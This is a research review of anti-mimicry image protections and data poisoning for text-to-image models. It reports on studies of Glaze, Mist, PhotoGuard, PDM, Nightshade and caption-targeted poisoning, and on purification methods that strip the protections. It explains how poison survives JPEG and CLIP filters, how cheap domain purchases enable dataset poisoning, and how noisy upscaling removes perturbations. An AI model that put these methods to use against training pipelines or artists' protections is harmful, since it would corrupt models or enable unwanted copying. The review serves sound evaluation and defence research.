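An independent study by Hönig and colleagues, published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, tested Glaze at its highest setting, and Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with a budget of 8/255. The researchers tried to imitate ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, using 18 pictures from each. For every artist and tool, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures for 2,000 steps, using a standard script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software. They had tuned the script's settings to produce good imitations of unprotected art. As a baseline, they trained a second model in the same way on the unprotected originals.

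Both models then generated pictures from the same ten prompts, including "a shoe" and "a village in a thunderstorm". Five crowd workers compared each pair, choosing the picture with the higher quality and, separately, the one that better matched the artist's style, ignoring quality. The success rate of the mimicry is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected art. If a tool has no effect, the votes split evenly, so 50% means "indistinguishable from mimicry of unprotected art". Very strong protection would bring the rate close to 0%.

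The researchers would have preferred artists as judges, but most of those they approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' limits. They argue that lay opinion matters anyway, because lay people buy art. To filter out careless answers, they accepted only workers who got at least 80% of the control questions right. The study also tested four ways of cleaning the pictures, which weakened all three tools. Without cleaning, the average success rates were:

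| Tool | Quality | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Mist | 9.0% | 19.4% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 30.8% |

All three tools made the imitations worse. They damaged quality more than style, which suggests that some of the imitations had visible flaws but still looked like the artist's work.

Glaze did much worse than its 2023 evaluation implies. A picture from the model trained on protected art can win a comparison if it succeeds as an imitation, which happened in about 6% of cases in 2023, or if the other picture fails, which happened in about 4%. Hönig and colleagues therefore expected such pictures to win at most 10% of comparisons. The pictures won about 30% on style, although the researchers had done nothing to get around the protection.

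The judges may explain part of the gap, since crowd workers can miss differences that artists see. But changing the script made a difference on its own. Hönig and colleagues trained twice on Glaze-protected pictures by one artist, Stas Voloshin. The protection worked with the script that the Glaze team had sent them but was much weaker with the Hugging Face script. They judged this comparison by eye and for a single artist, so it doesn't show how much the script matters on average.

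The Glaze team's script used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper names version 2.1. It also produced noticeably worse imitations from unprotected pictures. The two versions share an encoder, so Glaze must have shifted the latents equally in both tests, and the difference must arise later, when the denoiser learns from the latents or generates new pictures. Presumably a weak script's imitations are barely good enough even when it trains on clean pictures, so a small shift in style ruins them, while a better script's imitations remain good enough after the same shift. This explanation fits both observations, but nobody has tested it.

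A copier who gets poor results from one script can try another, perhaps without suspecting that the images are perturbed. Protection against one script is therefore weak evidence of protection against another.

Results also varied widely between artists. On style, the success rate against Glaze was 8% for one contemporary artist and 56% for another, so Glaze evidently didn't help the second. It protected the five contemporary artists better (success rates against it were 27% on style and 14% on quality) than the five historical ones (34% and 30%), perhaps because the base model already knew the historical styles. These figures are rough because each artist's rate comes from only 50 votes per question. The tools don't let artists check how vulnerable their own work is.

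### Ten methods under the same conditions

Park and colleagues compared their own generator, PDM, with nine older methods, but not with Glaze. Two of the nine have not yet appeared in this report. SDS uses a technique called score distillation, and CAAT computes its perturbations while retraining the layers that connect the caption to the picture.

The test used 20 people from a collection of celebrity photographs and 20 artists from WikiArt, with four pictures each. Every method had the same perturbation budget of 12/255. For each person or artist, the simulated copier trained a small LoRA add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the four protected pictures and generated 16 new ones. Software scored the results, with no human judges.

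For faces, the main score is FSS. It combines two measurements:

- FDFR is the share of generated pictures in which a face detector finds no face.
- ISM measures how much the detected faces resemble the real person. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and ISM is the average cosine similarity between these lists and the average list for the person's real photographs.

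FSS is (1 − FDFR) × ISM, calculated for each person and then averaged. A lower score means better protection, and a picture can lower it by showing no recognisable face or by showing somebody else's. For unprotected photographs, FDFR was 0.025 and ISM was 0.454, so FSS was 0.975 × 0.454 ≈ 0.443. Scores for protected photographs should be compared with this baseline rather than with 1, because even copies made from unprotected photographs score far below 1.

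For artworks, Park and colleagues used a similar measure, CSD. A network trained to describe artistic style turns each picture into a list of numbers, and CSD is the average cosine similarity between the lists for the generated pictures and those for the artist's originals. Again, a lower score means better protection.

| Method | FSS (faces) | Pictures without a detected face | CSD (artworks) |
|---|---|---|---|
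| No protection | 0.443 | 2.5% | 0.379 |
| SDS | 0.498 | 0.6% | 0.293 |
| RID | 0.362 | 5.0% | 0.374 |
| CAAT | 0.346 | 3.4% | 0.351 |
| AdvDM | 0.345 | 0.3% | 0.359 |
| MetaCloak | 0.331 | 3.4% | 0.330 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.311 | 5.0% | 0.324 |
| ACE | 0.185 | 13.8% | 0.329 |
| Mist | 0.152 | 13.4% | 0.263 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.151 | 15.9% | 0.254 |
| PDM | 0.061 | 39.4% | 0.156 |

PDM has the best score in every column. Its perturbations are a little more visible than most, so Park and colleagues also tested a weakened version. On faces, this version had a lower LPIPS (0.191) than any older method except SDS and still reached an FSS of 0.084, which means greater visibility does not explain PDM's lead.

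The ranking of the older methods is more surprising. PhotoGuard and Mist, which mainly shift the latent, did far better than Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak, which use a lot of computation to simulate the copier's training. MetaCloak, by far the slowest method, had an FSS more than twice PhotoGuard's. One likely reason is that LoRA training, like DreamBooth, does not change the encoder.

But the test conditions may also have suited some methods better than others. Anti-DreamBooth simulates training of the whole model, but the copier in this test trained only a small add-on. Park and colleagues also replaced Anti-DreamBooth's usual surrogate with Stable Diffusion 1.5. MetaCloak uses part of its allowed perturbation to survive blur and compression, which this test did not include. RID's published network was trained only on faces, which may be why it barely affected the artworks.

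SDS ranked fourth of the ten methods on artworks but was worse than no protection on faces, where a model trained on its protected photographs reproduced people more faithfully than one trained on clean photographs.

PhotoGuard's good results on artworks also conflict with the Glaze paper. Shan and colleagues adapted three existing protections for art, including PhotoGuard, and the best of the three succeeded in only 41% of ratings. Their version of PhotoGuard pulled the latent towards zero within an LPIPS of 0.05, while Park and colleagues used a target picture and allowed more visible changes, so a method's settings are evidently a better guide to its strength than its name.

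There are good reasons to be cautious about PDM's lead. Park and colleagues both developed PDM and chose the test. They trained PDM against Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, and the copier used the same model. PDM's training pictures came from the same two collections as the test pictures, although from different people and artists. Automatic scores for style are also a weak substitute for human judges, which is why both earlier studies relied on human ratings.

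The sample is also small. The unprotected score was 0.406 on the first ten people, so it must have been about 0.480 on the other ten. The choice of people alone therefore changes the baseline by more than the gap between Anti-DreamBooth and RID. The comparison is fairer than this suggests because all methods were tested on the same people, but the ranking in the middle of the table is not very reliable. The gap between PDM and the rest is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, at least for this model.

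### When the copier uses a different model

A copier in 2026 has little reason to use Stable Diffusion 1.5. Park and colleagues therefore took faces protected against that model and gave them to copiers with two others, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) from 2023. This test covered ten people and five of the nine older methods. The table shows FSS:

| Method | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
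|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| CAAT | 0.334 | 0.364 | 0.685 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.701 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

The methods kept most of their effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but this is an easy test because versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an image encoder. SDXL has a different image encoder, text encoders and denoiser. On SDXL, all five older methods tested scored slightly worse than no protection. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that any of these methods worked.

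PDM still lowered the score on SDXL, from 0.662 to 0.461. But SDXL learns faces so much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 that a copier using it on PDM-protected photographs gets a closer likeness than one using Stable Diffusion 1.5 on unprotected photographs, which scored 0.406.

The training script for SDXL also enlarged the pictures from 512 to 1,024 pixels a side. Enlarging blends neighbouring pixels, so it may have weakened the perturbations, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the change of model. The practical result is the same, since a copier who uses SDXL normally works at that size.

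These figures seem to conflict with the Glaze team's 2023 result, in which protection survived a change of encoder in over 90% of ratings. Glaze might transfer better than the five methods tested here, or the encoders in the 2023 test might have been more alike. Both explanations remain possible because Park and colleagues did not test Glaze and the two studies measured success differently.

### Editing a single picture

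Protection against editing has a different aim from protection against fine-tuning. PhotoGuard is meant to make an edited photograph look wrong or unrelated to the original. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who copies a protected picture and edits it still gets an image that matches the prompt.

They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit clean and PhotoGuard-protected versions of photographs from Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned pictures. Some prompts were close to the original caption. For example, the prompt for a photograph of a girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin was "A young boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house". Others described something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch. In a second experiment, they asked the model to change the style of photographs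 protected with PhotoGuard and of paintings protected with Mist or Glaze.

Two automatic measures, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, scored how well each edited picture matched its prompt. The table gives the share of pictures for which the protected version matched the prompt at least as well as the clean one:

| Edit | Protection | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar content | PhotoGuard | 54% | 62% |
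| Unrelated content | PhotoGuard | 62% | 68% |
| New style, photographs | PhotoGuard | 78% | 68% |
| New style, paintings | Mist | 54% | 57% |
| New style, paintings | Glaze | 54% | 57% |

If the perturbations obstructed the prompt, these shares should be well below half. All of them are above half, though only slightly for Mist and Glaze, and the count includes pictures whose score didn't change.

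In an edit of this kind, the denoiser replaces noise with content that fits the prompt. Tang and colleagues argue that a perturbation leaves the latent noisier than usual, so the denoiser can replace more of the picture. To test this, they used random noise of about five colour steps instead of the computed perturbation, and the edits again followed the prompts better. This supports their account, since random noise contains nothing designed to mislead the model.

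They conclude that perturbations may help the copier, but their scores don't justify that conclusion for every kind of misuse. CLIP-S and PAC-S++ compare the edited picture with the text and ignore the original photograph. If someone edits a photograph of a girl at a cabin with a prompt for two cats on a couch, and the result matches the prompt, the score is high even if nothing of the girl remains. She would consider that a success, because she fears an edit that follows the prompt and still looks like her.

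*PREEMPT* (2026) measures how much of the original survives an edit. After edits to content, attributes, style and layout, unprotected pictures had an average semantic similarity of 0.729. Mist lowered this to 0.469, PhotoGuard to 0.453 and AdvDM to 0.270. Although AdvDM lowered similarity the most, it was one of the weaker methods against fine-tuning, so results from one kind of copying do not carry over to the other.

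The two findings are compatible because a perturbation can make an edit resemble its source less while allowing it to match the prompt more closely. This helps a person who does not want to appear in a fake, but is less useful to a photographer who objects to any convincing picture made from their work.

### Newer editors

Most of the editing results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks and then enlarges its input. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use a transformer, which processes the picture as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3. All the methods it compared, including its own, tended to protect less well on Stable Diffusion 3 than on 1.5.

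Some new editors also use the photograph differently. In the older kind of edit, the output starts as a noisy version of the photograph. *Copying As Defense* (2026) reports that in FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, two recent editing models, the transformer instead receives one sequence made up of the tokens of the instruction, the picture it is generating, and the photograph, which serves as context. At 512 by 512 pixels, the photograph and the generated picture each take up 1,024 tokens. A perturbation that raises the error in removing noise from the photograph therefore targets a step that these editors don't perform. The encoder still processes the photograph, so an encoder objective such as PhotoGuard's is still relevant, but the publisher has to recompute the perturbation for the new encoder.

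Researchers can compute perturbations directly on editors whose weights are public. *Copying As Defense* does this for PhotoGuard and three other protections on the two editors. *BlurGuard* (2025) does the same on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and reports stronger protection than older methods on nearly all its measures. *SPIN* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the copier's instruction. It computes its perturbations over slightly varied stages of the edit and tests them with instructions not used in the computation. All these methods still require the publisher to guess the right editor. A copier can escape a perturbation by using a different editor, and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) treats this possibility as part of any realistic test. If the editor is a commercial service with secret weights, the publisher cannot compute a perturbation on it and depends on transfer from another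 model.

Photographs often have more pixels than an editor accepts, so even the editor a perturbation was designed against may not receive the image at its published size. The software shrinks it first, whether or not the person copying it wants to weaken the protection. Shrinking each side by a factor of four merges each block of 16 pixels into one, and where a perturbation pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, the pushes largely cancel.

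*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) tested resized protected photographs with three editors from the recent FLUX.2 family. It used LPIPS to measure how much the protection changed the edits, with higher values meaning a larger change. At the reduction in size that weakened protection most, no published protection exceeded 0.097, so the edits were almost the same as those of unprotected photographs. Computing the perturbations through random transformations, as MetaCloak does, helped somewhat. With this change, Mist had the best result of the older methods, between 0.166 and 0.192 depending on the editor.

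The paper's own method, SRIM, scored between 0.386 and 0.463 on the same three editors. It transferred from the smallest editor to one with a transformer eight times as large, although its lead shrank as the models grew. These are the most encouraging results for any current editor, but they come from the method's developers. LPIPS also doesn't distinguish failed edits from edits that merely came out differently, and a different but convincing fake still gives a copier what they wanted.

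## Training experiments that try to corrupt a whole model

Glaze and similar tools can only affect someone who fine-tunes a model on the protected pictures or edits them. Nightshade, published at a security conference in 2024, targets the training of the base model. If enough publishers post altered pictures of dogs, a model trained on them should produce pictures of something else when a user asks for a dog.

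The Nightshade team argued that the size of the whole training set is the wrong measure of how hard a model is to corrupt. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, notes that many people had expected large training sets to make models robust, because any one publisher contributes so few of the pictures.

### Concept sparsity

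In this research, a concept is a word for something a model can draw, such as "dog", "hat" or an art style. Most pictures in a training set don't show a dog and teach the model little about what a dog looks like, so poison images of dogs only have to outweigh the clean images of dogs.

The team called the shortage of images per concept "concept sparsity" and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION with about 600 million pairs of images and captions, selected for attractive pictures. More than 92% of the concepts appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04% of the total.

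Counting only captions that contain a given word misses some relevant pictures, since pictures of puppies also teach a model about dogs. The team therefore made a second count that included related words. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to turn each word into a list of numbers, and treated two words as related if their lists were close enough. Even on this count, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to fewer than 1.2 million pictures, or 0.2% of the total.

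### How Nightshade makes a poison image

The crudest way to poison a concept is to mislabel pictures, for example by captioning photographs of cats as dogs. The Nightshade team found that 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pairs could corrupt a concept. But anyone who looks at such a pair can see that it is wrong, and so can software that compares pictures with captions. Nightshade's images match their captions. To poison "dog" so that the model draws cats, the program does the following:

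1. It selects captions. From a public collection, it takes captions that CLIP's text encoder places close to the word "dog", and picks some of them at random. Each caption comes with a real picture of a dog.
2. It generates anchor images. It gives an existing image generator a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" and keeps the results.
3. It perturbs each real dog picture X so that its latent moves towards the latent of an anchor image X_A.

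In the third step, the program looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

D(E(X + δ), E(X_A)), subject to LPIPS(X, X + δ) ≤ 0.07

where E is again the surrogate's encoder and D measures the distance between two latents. Glaze has a similar objective with a limit of 0.05, but Nightshade's target shows a different subject, and its limit allows a more visible change.

During training, the denoiser receives only the latent and the caption, so it learns to connect something resembling a cat with the word "dog". The anchors are generated images because pictures made from one short prompt resemble each other. Real photographs of cats differ in pose, lighting and background, and the errors they introduce would partly cancel. ACE similarly gives every protected picture the same error.

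### The training runs

The team trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. They also trained three already trained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 more pairs each. They tested attacks on 121 concepts, both everyday objects and art styles, across these models. CLIP classified the generated pictures, and 185 people judged whether they matched the prompts.

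Nightshade's attacks succeeded in 70 to 80% of cases with 50 poison images and in more than 84% with 200. It therefore needed far fewer images than mislabelling did. Further training on clean pictures gradually weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The damage also spread to related concepts. A model with a poisoned "dog" drew worse puppies and wolves, which *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes to models representing related words similarly. This helps publishers, because a user can't avoid the damage just by choosing a synonym. It also makes a poisoned model easier to notice.

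### How many images a large model would need

The Nightshade team added more clean images of a concept to the small model's training set. The number of poison images needed for a success rate above 90% rose in proportion to the number of clean images, averaging about 2% of the clean images related to the concept.

At 2%, the number of poison images is about 45 for a concept with 2,260 clean images and 19,720 for one with 986,000. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, and the larger one assumes that the proportion still holds for a concept more than 400 times the size. Nobody has published a training run that checks this.

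The best-known claim about Nightshade is that fewer than 100 images can corrupt a concept in SDXL, whose original training set was far larger than a million pairs. This was possible because the team updated the finished model with 100,000 pairs instead of training it from scratch. A concept with 986,000 pictures among LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million would appear about 164 times in 100,000 pairs drawn at random. If the update contained roughly that many clean pictures of the concept, 100 added poison images made up more than a third of the concept's pictures in the update.

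So the 100-image figure applies to a company that updates an existing model with a small set of new pictures. Developers do often build new versions on older ones, but an update with 100 million new pictures would include about 164,000 of this concept, and 2% of those is more than 3,000.

Even 19,720 images are only about 0.003% of 600 million, but getting enough publishers to coordinate is difficult. For example, 200 artists could reach that number by each posting 100 poisoned pictures of the same concept, but they would all have to use the same anchor concept, and the company would have to collect nearly all of the pictures.

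Getting pictures into a collection may be the easier part. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) searched a LAION collection of 400 million images for ones hosted on web domains that anyone could buy, and calculated how many an attacker could control for $1,000. The researchers then simulated the purchase by replacing images in their own copy. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the collection, they made a CLIP model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. That is a much smaller dose than Nightshade's, but the aim was also much narrower. The attack only had to change how CLIP, which does not generate images, labeled one picture, so it did not have to outweigh every clean picture of a concept.

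### When the whole model breaks down

The Nightshade paper tested poisoning many concepts at once. After about 250 separate attacks, SDXL no longer produced meaningful pictures, even for concepts that nobody had poisoned.

Ding and colleagues studied this general breakdown, which they call model implosion. They chose concepts from the 500 most frequent nouns in their captions and assigned each a random wrong subject. Poison for each concept made up 0.08% of the training pairs, or 40 images in a fine-tuning set of 50,000. They then prompted the models to draw 1,000 concepts, half of which were never candidates for poisoning.

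The table shows what they call model utility, the share of generated pictures that both match the prompt and look good according to two automatic scores. These runs used mislabelled pictures:

| Concepts poisoned | Poison in training set | SD 2.1, fine-tuned | SDXL, fine-tuned | Small model, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.891 | 0.877 | 0.728 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.181 | 0.495 | 0.522 |
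| 250 | 20% | 0.170 | 0.456 | 0.468 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.116 | 0.384 | 0.478 |

Most of the damage came with the first 100 poisoned concepts, and it was nearly as bad for clean concepts. At that point, 85.0% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures matched the prompt for poisoned concepts, and 85.4% did for clean ones. The damage therefore went beyond teaching the model 100 wrong meanings. Its pictures had become ugly, and many were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the part of the model that turns latents back into pixels handles unusual latents poorly.

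They also ran Nightshade's own code on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model broke down in the same way, but they had to poison more concepts than when they used mislabelled pictures.

Cross-attention, a component of the denoiser, links words in the prompt to regions of the picture. In an undamaged model, a map of these links for the word "bird" shows the outline of a bird. If only "bird" has been poisoned to mean "chandelier", the map shows a chandelier. In a model that has broken down, the map shows scattered noise, and the maps for different words in one prompt look nearly the same.

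To explain this, Ding and colleagues calculate an "alignment difficulty" (AD) for a training set:

AD = 0.8 · feature difficulty + 0.2 · structure difficulty

The feature part depends on how far pictures are from their own captions, measured with CLIP. The structure part depends on whether similar pictures have similar captions. When the researchers poisoned 500 concepts in the data for the model trained from scratch, the feature part rose from 0.513 to 0.703, the structure part barely changed, and AD rose from 0.440 to 0.592.

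Ding and colleagues prove that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts. They do not prove that a high AD makes a model break down, though their experiments mostly support this. For example, poisoning 500 less common nouns gave almost the same AD as poisoning the 500 most common ones, and did almost the same damage to clean concepts. But the relation isn't exact, since the model trained from scratch was slightly better with 500 poisoned concepts than with 250, even though AD was higher with 500.

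The smallest share of poisoned training pairs in these experiments was 8% (second column of the table). For a commercial model trained on 600 million pairs, that would be 48 million poison images. A smaller share might also do damage, but the experiments did not test one. Ding and colleagues found that conventional defences could neither stop the breakdown nor repair it efficiently, and they recommend going back to a version of the model saved before the poisoning. The company would lose the money spent on the failed training run but would still have a working model, so the damage would not be permanent.

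### What a model builder can do about the poison

The Nightshade team tested several defences, including filtering by loss. A poison image has a high training loss on a clean model because its latent does not match its caption, so a builder can discard the image-caption pairs with the highest loss. In the team's tests, this filter caught fewer than half of the poison images, and the rest were enough for the attack to succeed.

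Another defence uses a model such as CLIP to compare each picture with its caption and discards pairs that don't match. This works well against mislabelled pictures but much less well against Nightshade. Nightshade's perturbation targets the generator's encoder, which is a different network from CLIP, so CLIP still matches an altered picture of a dog to a caption about a dog.

Recaptioning fails for the same reason. If the builder replaces the original caption with a software-generated one, an image that looks like a dog is still captioned "dog", so the poison survives. But this discards the captions carefully chosen in Nightshade's first step, which may weaken the poison somewhat.

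These results date from 2023 and 2024. LightShed, a detector from 2025, recognises Nightshade's perturbations far more reliably than these filters do.

Recaptioning has become standard practice for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 13 image generators. Of the ten that described their training data, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions written by vision-language models, which describe pictures in words.

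Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's developers, also identify a serious weakness in Nightshade. Its perturbations depend on the image encoder of the model under attack, so they expect poison computed for one model to have little effect on others. The original Nightshade paper, however, reported that the poison transferred between its test models. Their expectation fits the fine-tuning results, in which five older protections had no measurable effect on SDXL. A publisher who uses Nightshade today is relying on the next generation of models having an encoder similar to Stable Diffusion's.

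### Poisoning through the captions

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by attacking the captioning model instead. To make a generator draw statues when a user asks for a cat, they perturb a picture of a statue until the captioning model describes it as a cat. The builder's captioning software then pairs the picture with the wrong caption, and any image generator can learn from that pair, whatever its encoder.

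The perturbation works much like PhotoGuard's. It moves the captioning model's internal description of the statue towards that of a real cat picture, within a budget of 16/255. In tests with three public captioning models, it produced the wrong caption for about 72% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 91% of pictures from a collection of detailed photographs.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned existing generators on 12,500 image-caption pairs and tried to poison 25 concepts with 125 images each. They counted an attack as successful when CLIP did not recognise the requested concept in a generated picture. On the photographs captioned by the strongest captioning model, the success rate was 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX. These rates are high, but poison made up a quarter of the training set, and the researchers used only poison images that had already fooled the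 captioning model.

Smaller doses had a considerable effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poison images per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

The first row is above zero because a clean model sometimes draws a picture that CLIP classifies wrongly.

Wu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch, which is closer to how companies build a new model. They used about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poison images for each of the 25 concepts, so poison made up only 2.5% of the set. The attack succeeded in 97% of cases. They trained only one model this way because it took ten days on a data-centre processor. They did not vary the amount of poison.

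The builder has better defences here than against Nightshade, at least at first. Saving each picture as a compressed JPEG before captioning it removed the effect completely. Discarding pairs whose picture and caption don't match also removed it completely, but 5% of the clean pairs were lost too. A loss filter at the same setting caught only 45% of the poison, similar to the result in the Nightshade tests.

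Wu and colleagues then changed the perturbation to withstand the two successful defences. They included an approximation of JPEG compression when computing it, and added a term that raises CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the wrong caption. Compression now stopped only 11% of the mislabelling, and the matching filter removed only 6% of the poison. These tests used the four pairs of concepts on which the attack had worked best, so they probably overstate how well it works in general.

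A determined builder can go further with DiffPure, a method that adds noise to each picture and removes it again with a diffusion model. DiffPure reduced mislabelling to 1.7%, but it also made the captions so much worse that the usual quality filter would have discarded over a quarter of the training pairs. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, 100 million pictures would take one card over 140 years. Faster hardware or lower-quality cleaning would help, but the computing time is a realistic obstacle at this scale. It matters less to someone copying one artist, who needs to clean only 20 pictures.

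The builder can also keep the captioning model secret. Perturbations computed on one captioning model worked on others less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on eight public image encoders at once. These made Microsoft's commercial captioning service give wrong captions in 42% of cases and Google's in 45%. An attacker can pay a fraction of a cent to have each picture captioned, then post only the pictures that work. Models fine-tuned on such pictures with Microsoft's and Google's captions generated the wrong thing in 82% and 73% of cases, respectively. The researchers reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it saw no security impact.

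### Who has repeated these experiments

All the studies that measured how many images it takes to corrupt a text-to-image model in this way come from the Chicago group. Ding and colleagues confirmed the general breakdown with new models and a new measure of damage, but several of them also co-wrote the Nightshade paper, and they used its code.

Research by another group supports Nightshade's finding that damage spreads to related concepts. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) poisoned models so that harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", produced unsafe images. The poison also affected prompts that the researchers had not targeted, and they identified similarity between concepts as an important cause. Their poison was of a different kind from Nightshade's, and they regarded the spread as a flaw because it makes the attack easier to discover.

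*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) studied whether poison can change which features appear together in generated images. The researchers allowed for chance more carefully, training ten models for each configuration. But their generators did not take text prompts, so the experiments did not test the link between words and pictures that Nightshade attacks.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Nightshade at the scale of a commercial image generator. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), poisoning attacks on text-to-image models mostly target fine-tuning. The largest models trained from scratch in the studies described here used a million image-text pairs for Nightshade, 150,000 for the study of general breakdown and 500,000 for the attack on captions. LAION-Aesthetic is 600 times larger than even the Nightshade training set, and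 the 2% relation was measured at that small scale.

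## Tests in which the copier cleans the images first

Someone copying a single artist has only about 20 pictures to clean and can spend several minutes on each. Purifying them first takes little effort, and in published tests it usually removes most of the protection.

### Why redrawing a picture removes its perturbation

A perturbation's effect depends on the direction of many small changes. The copier doesn't know these directions, but adding random noise can disturb all of them at once. Suppose two neighbouring colour values were both 128, and the publisher's tool raised one to 140 and lowered the other to 116. Noise might then change them to 126 and 131, making the value the tool lowered the higher of the two.

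Adding random noise to an image weakens a perturbation but does not erase it. Over thousands of colour values, the random changes partly cancel out while the perturbation's changes still add up, so a network can pick up some of the pattern. The noise also makes the image less useful for training. Most purification methods therefore add noise and then use a generative model to remove it.

The denoising model has learned what natural pictures look like. It can't recover the exact values under the noise, so it fills in what usually belongs there, such as skin, canvas or brushstrokes. The tool's pattern rarely occurs in natural pictures, so the model is unlikely to restore it. Adding more noise removes the perturbation more thoroughly, but the model then has to fill in more of the picture, and at some point the copier loses the brushwork they wanted to copy.

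A perturbation could in principle disrupt the cleaning model too, but it usually doesn't, because the publisher's tool computed it on a different model. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* argues that such a failure does more harm with generators than with classifiers. An adversarial example that doesn't transfer to another classifier still works against the one it was made for. But a generator that the perturbation doesn't disrupt redraws the protected picture without it, and the copier can then use the picture with any model, including the one the publisher's tool targeted.

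### From added noise to image editors

The simplest method is to add a little noise to the images and train on the result. DiffPure (2022), originally used to clean adversarial examples for classifiers, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. GrIDPure, a later variant, cuts each image into overlapping tiles, cleans each tile with less noise, and averages the overlaps.

Hönig and colleagues developed noisy upscaling from a method that the Glaze team had already tested. In that version, the copier compresses the picture as a JPEG to weaken the perturbation, then enlarges it with an upscaler, a diffusion model that adds plausible detail. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler magnified the flaws left by compression. Its developers had trained it on pictures with random noise, so noise was the kind of damage it could repair. They therefore added noise instead of compressing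 the picture, which made a weak method the strongest in their study.

IMPRESS uses a trace that the perturbation leaves in the picture. An ordinary picture barely changes when an encoder compresses it into a latent and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels, but a protected picture changes more. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for photographs of faces, the LPIPS between a photograph and its reconstruction was 0.032 without protection and 0.119 with AdvDM. IMPRESS adjusts the protected picture so that it changes less when encoded and decoded, while keeping it similar to the version the copier downloaded.

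A copier can also give the picture to a general-purpose image-editing model and prompt it to remove the noise. The model then compresses and redraws the picture, as it would for any other request. The copier needs no knowledge of perturbations and no special software.

### Cleaning Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

In Hönig and colleagues' comparisons, a mimicry success rate of 50% meant that the protection made no difference. Without cleaning, the rate was well below 50% for all three tools. After noisy upscaling, the median rate across the ten artists was above 40% for every tool.

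Adding noise and using DiffPure also weakened all three tools considerably. The researchers built a more elaborate version of IMPRESS, which needs access to the model's internals, but it had no clear advantage. A copier can therefore use the most effective method even with a commercial service that only accepts pictures for fine-tuning.

Hönig and colleagues describe the best imitations as indistinguishable, on average, from those based on unprotected art. This slightly overstates the result for noisy upscaling alone, which was a little over 40%, when 50% would mean no difference. They also took the judges' favourite among the four cleaning methods for each prompt, and this selection beat the unprotected baseline for all three tools. A real copier can also choose the best of four attempts, but the baseline had only one attempt per prompt, so the result does not mean that cleaned art trains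 a model better than unprotected art.

After cleaning, imitation still worked better for some artists than for others, and it worked worst for those whose style the model reproduced poorly even from unprotected pictures. In many of the cases where all five judges preferred the imitation made from unprotected art, the one made from cleaned art was clear and free of the perturbation's usual flaws, but neither matched the artist's style well. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with certain styles more than any surviving protection.

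### The exchange with the Glaze team

The IMPRESS paper claimed that its method could get around Glaze. In a 2023 reply, summarised by Hönig and colleagues, Shan and colleagues objected that the evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judges. They also argued that purification has little effect except for famous historical artists, whose work the base model has already learned.

Hönig and colleagues used human judges, and half of their ten artists were contemporary. With noisy upscaling, the success rate was 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. So the second objection does not hold for purification in general, although the sample is small.

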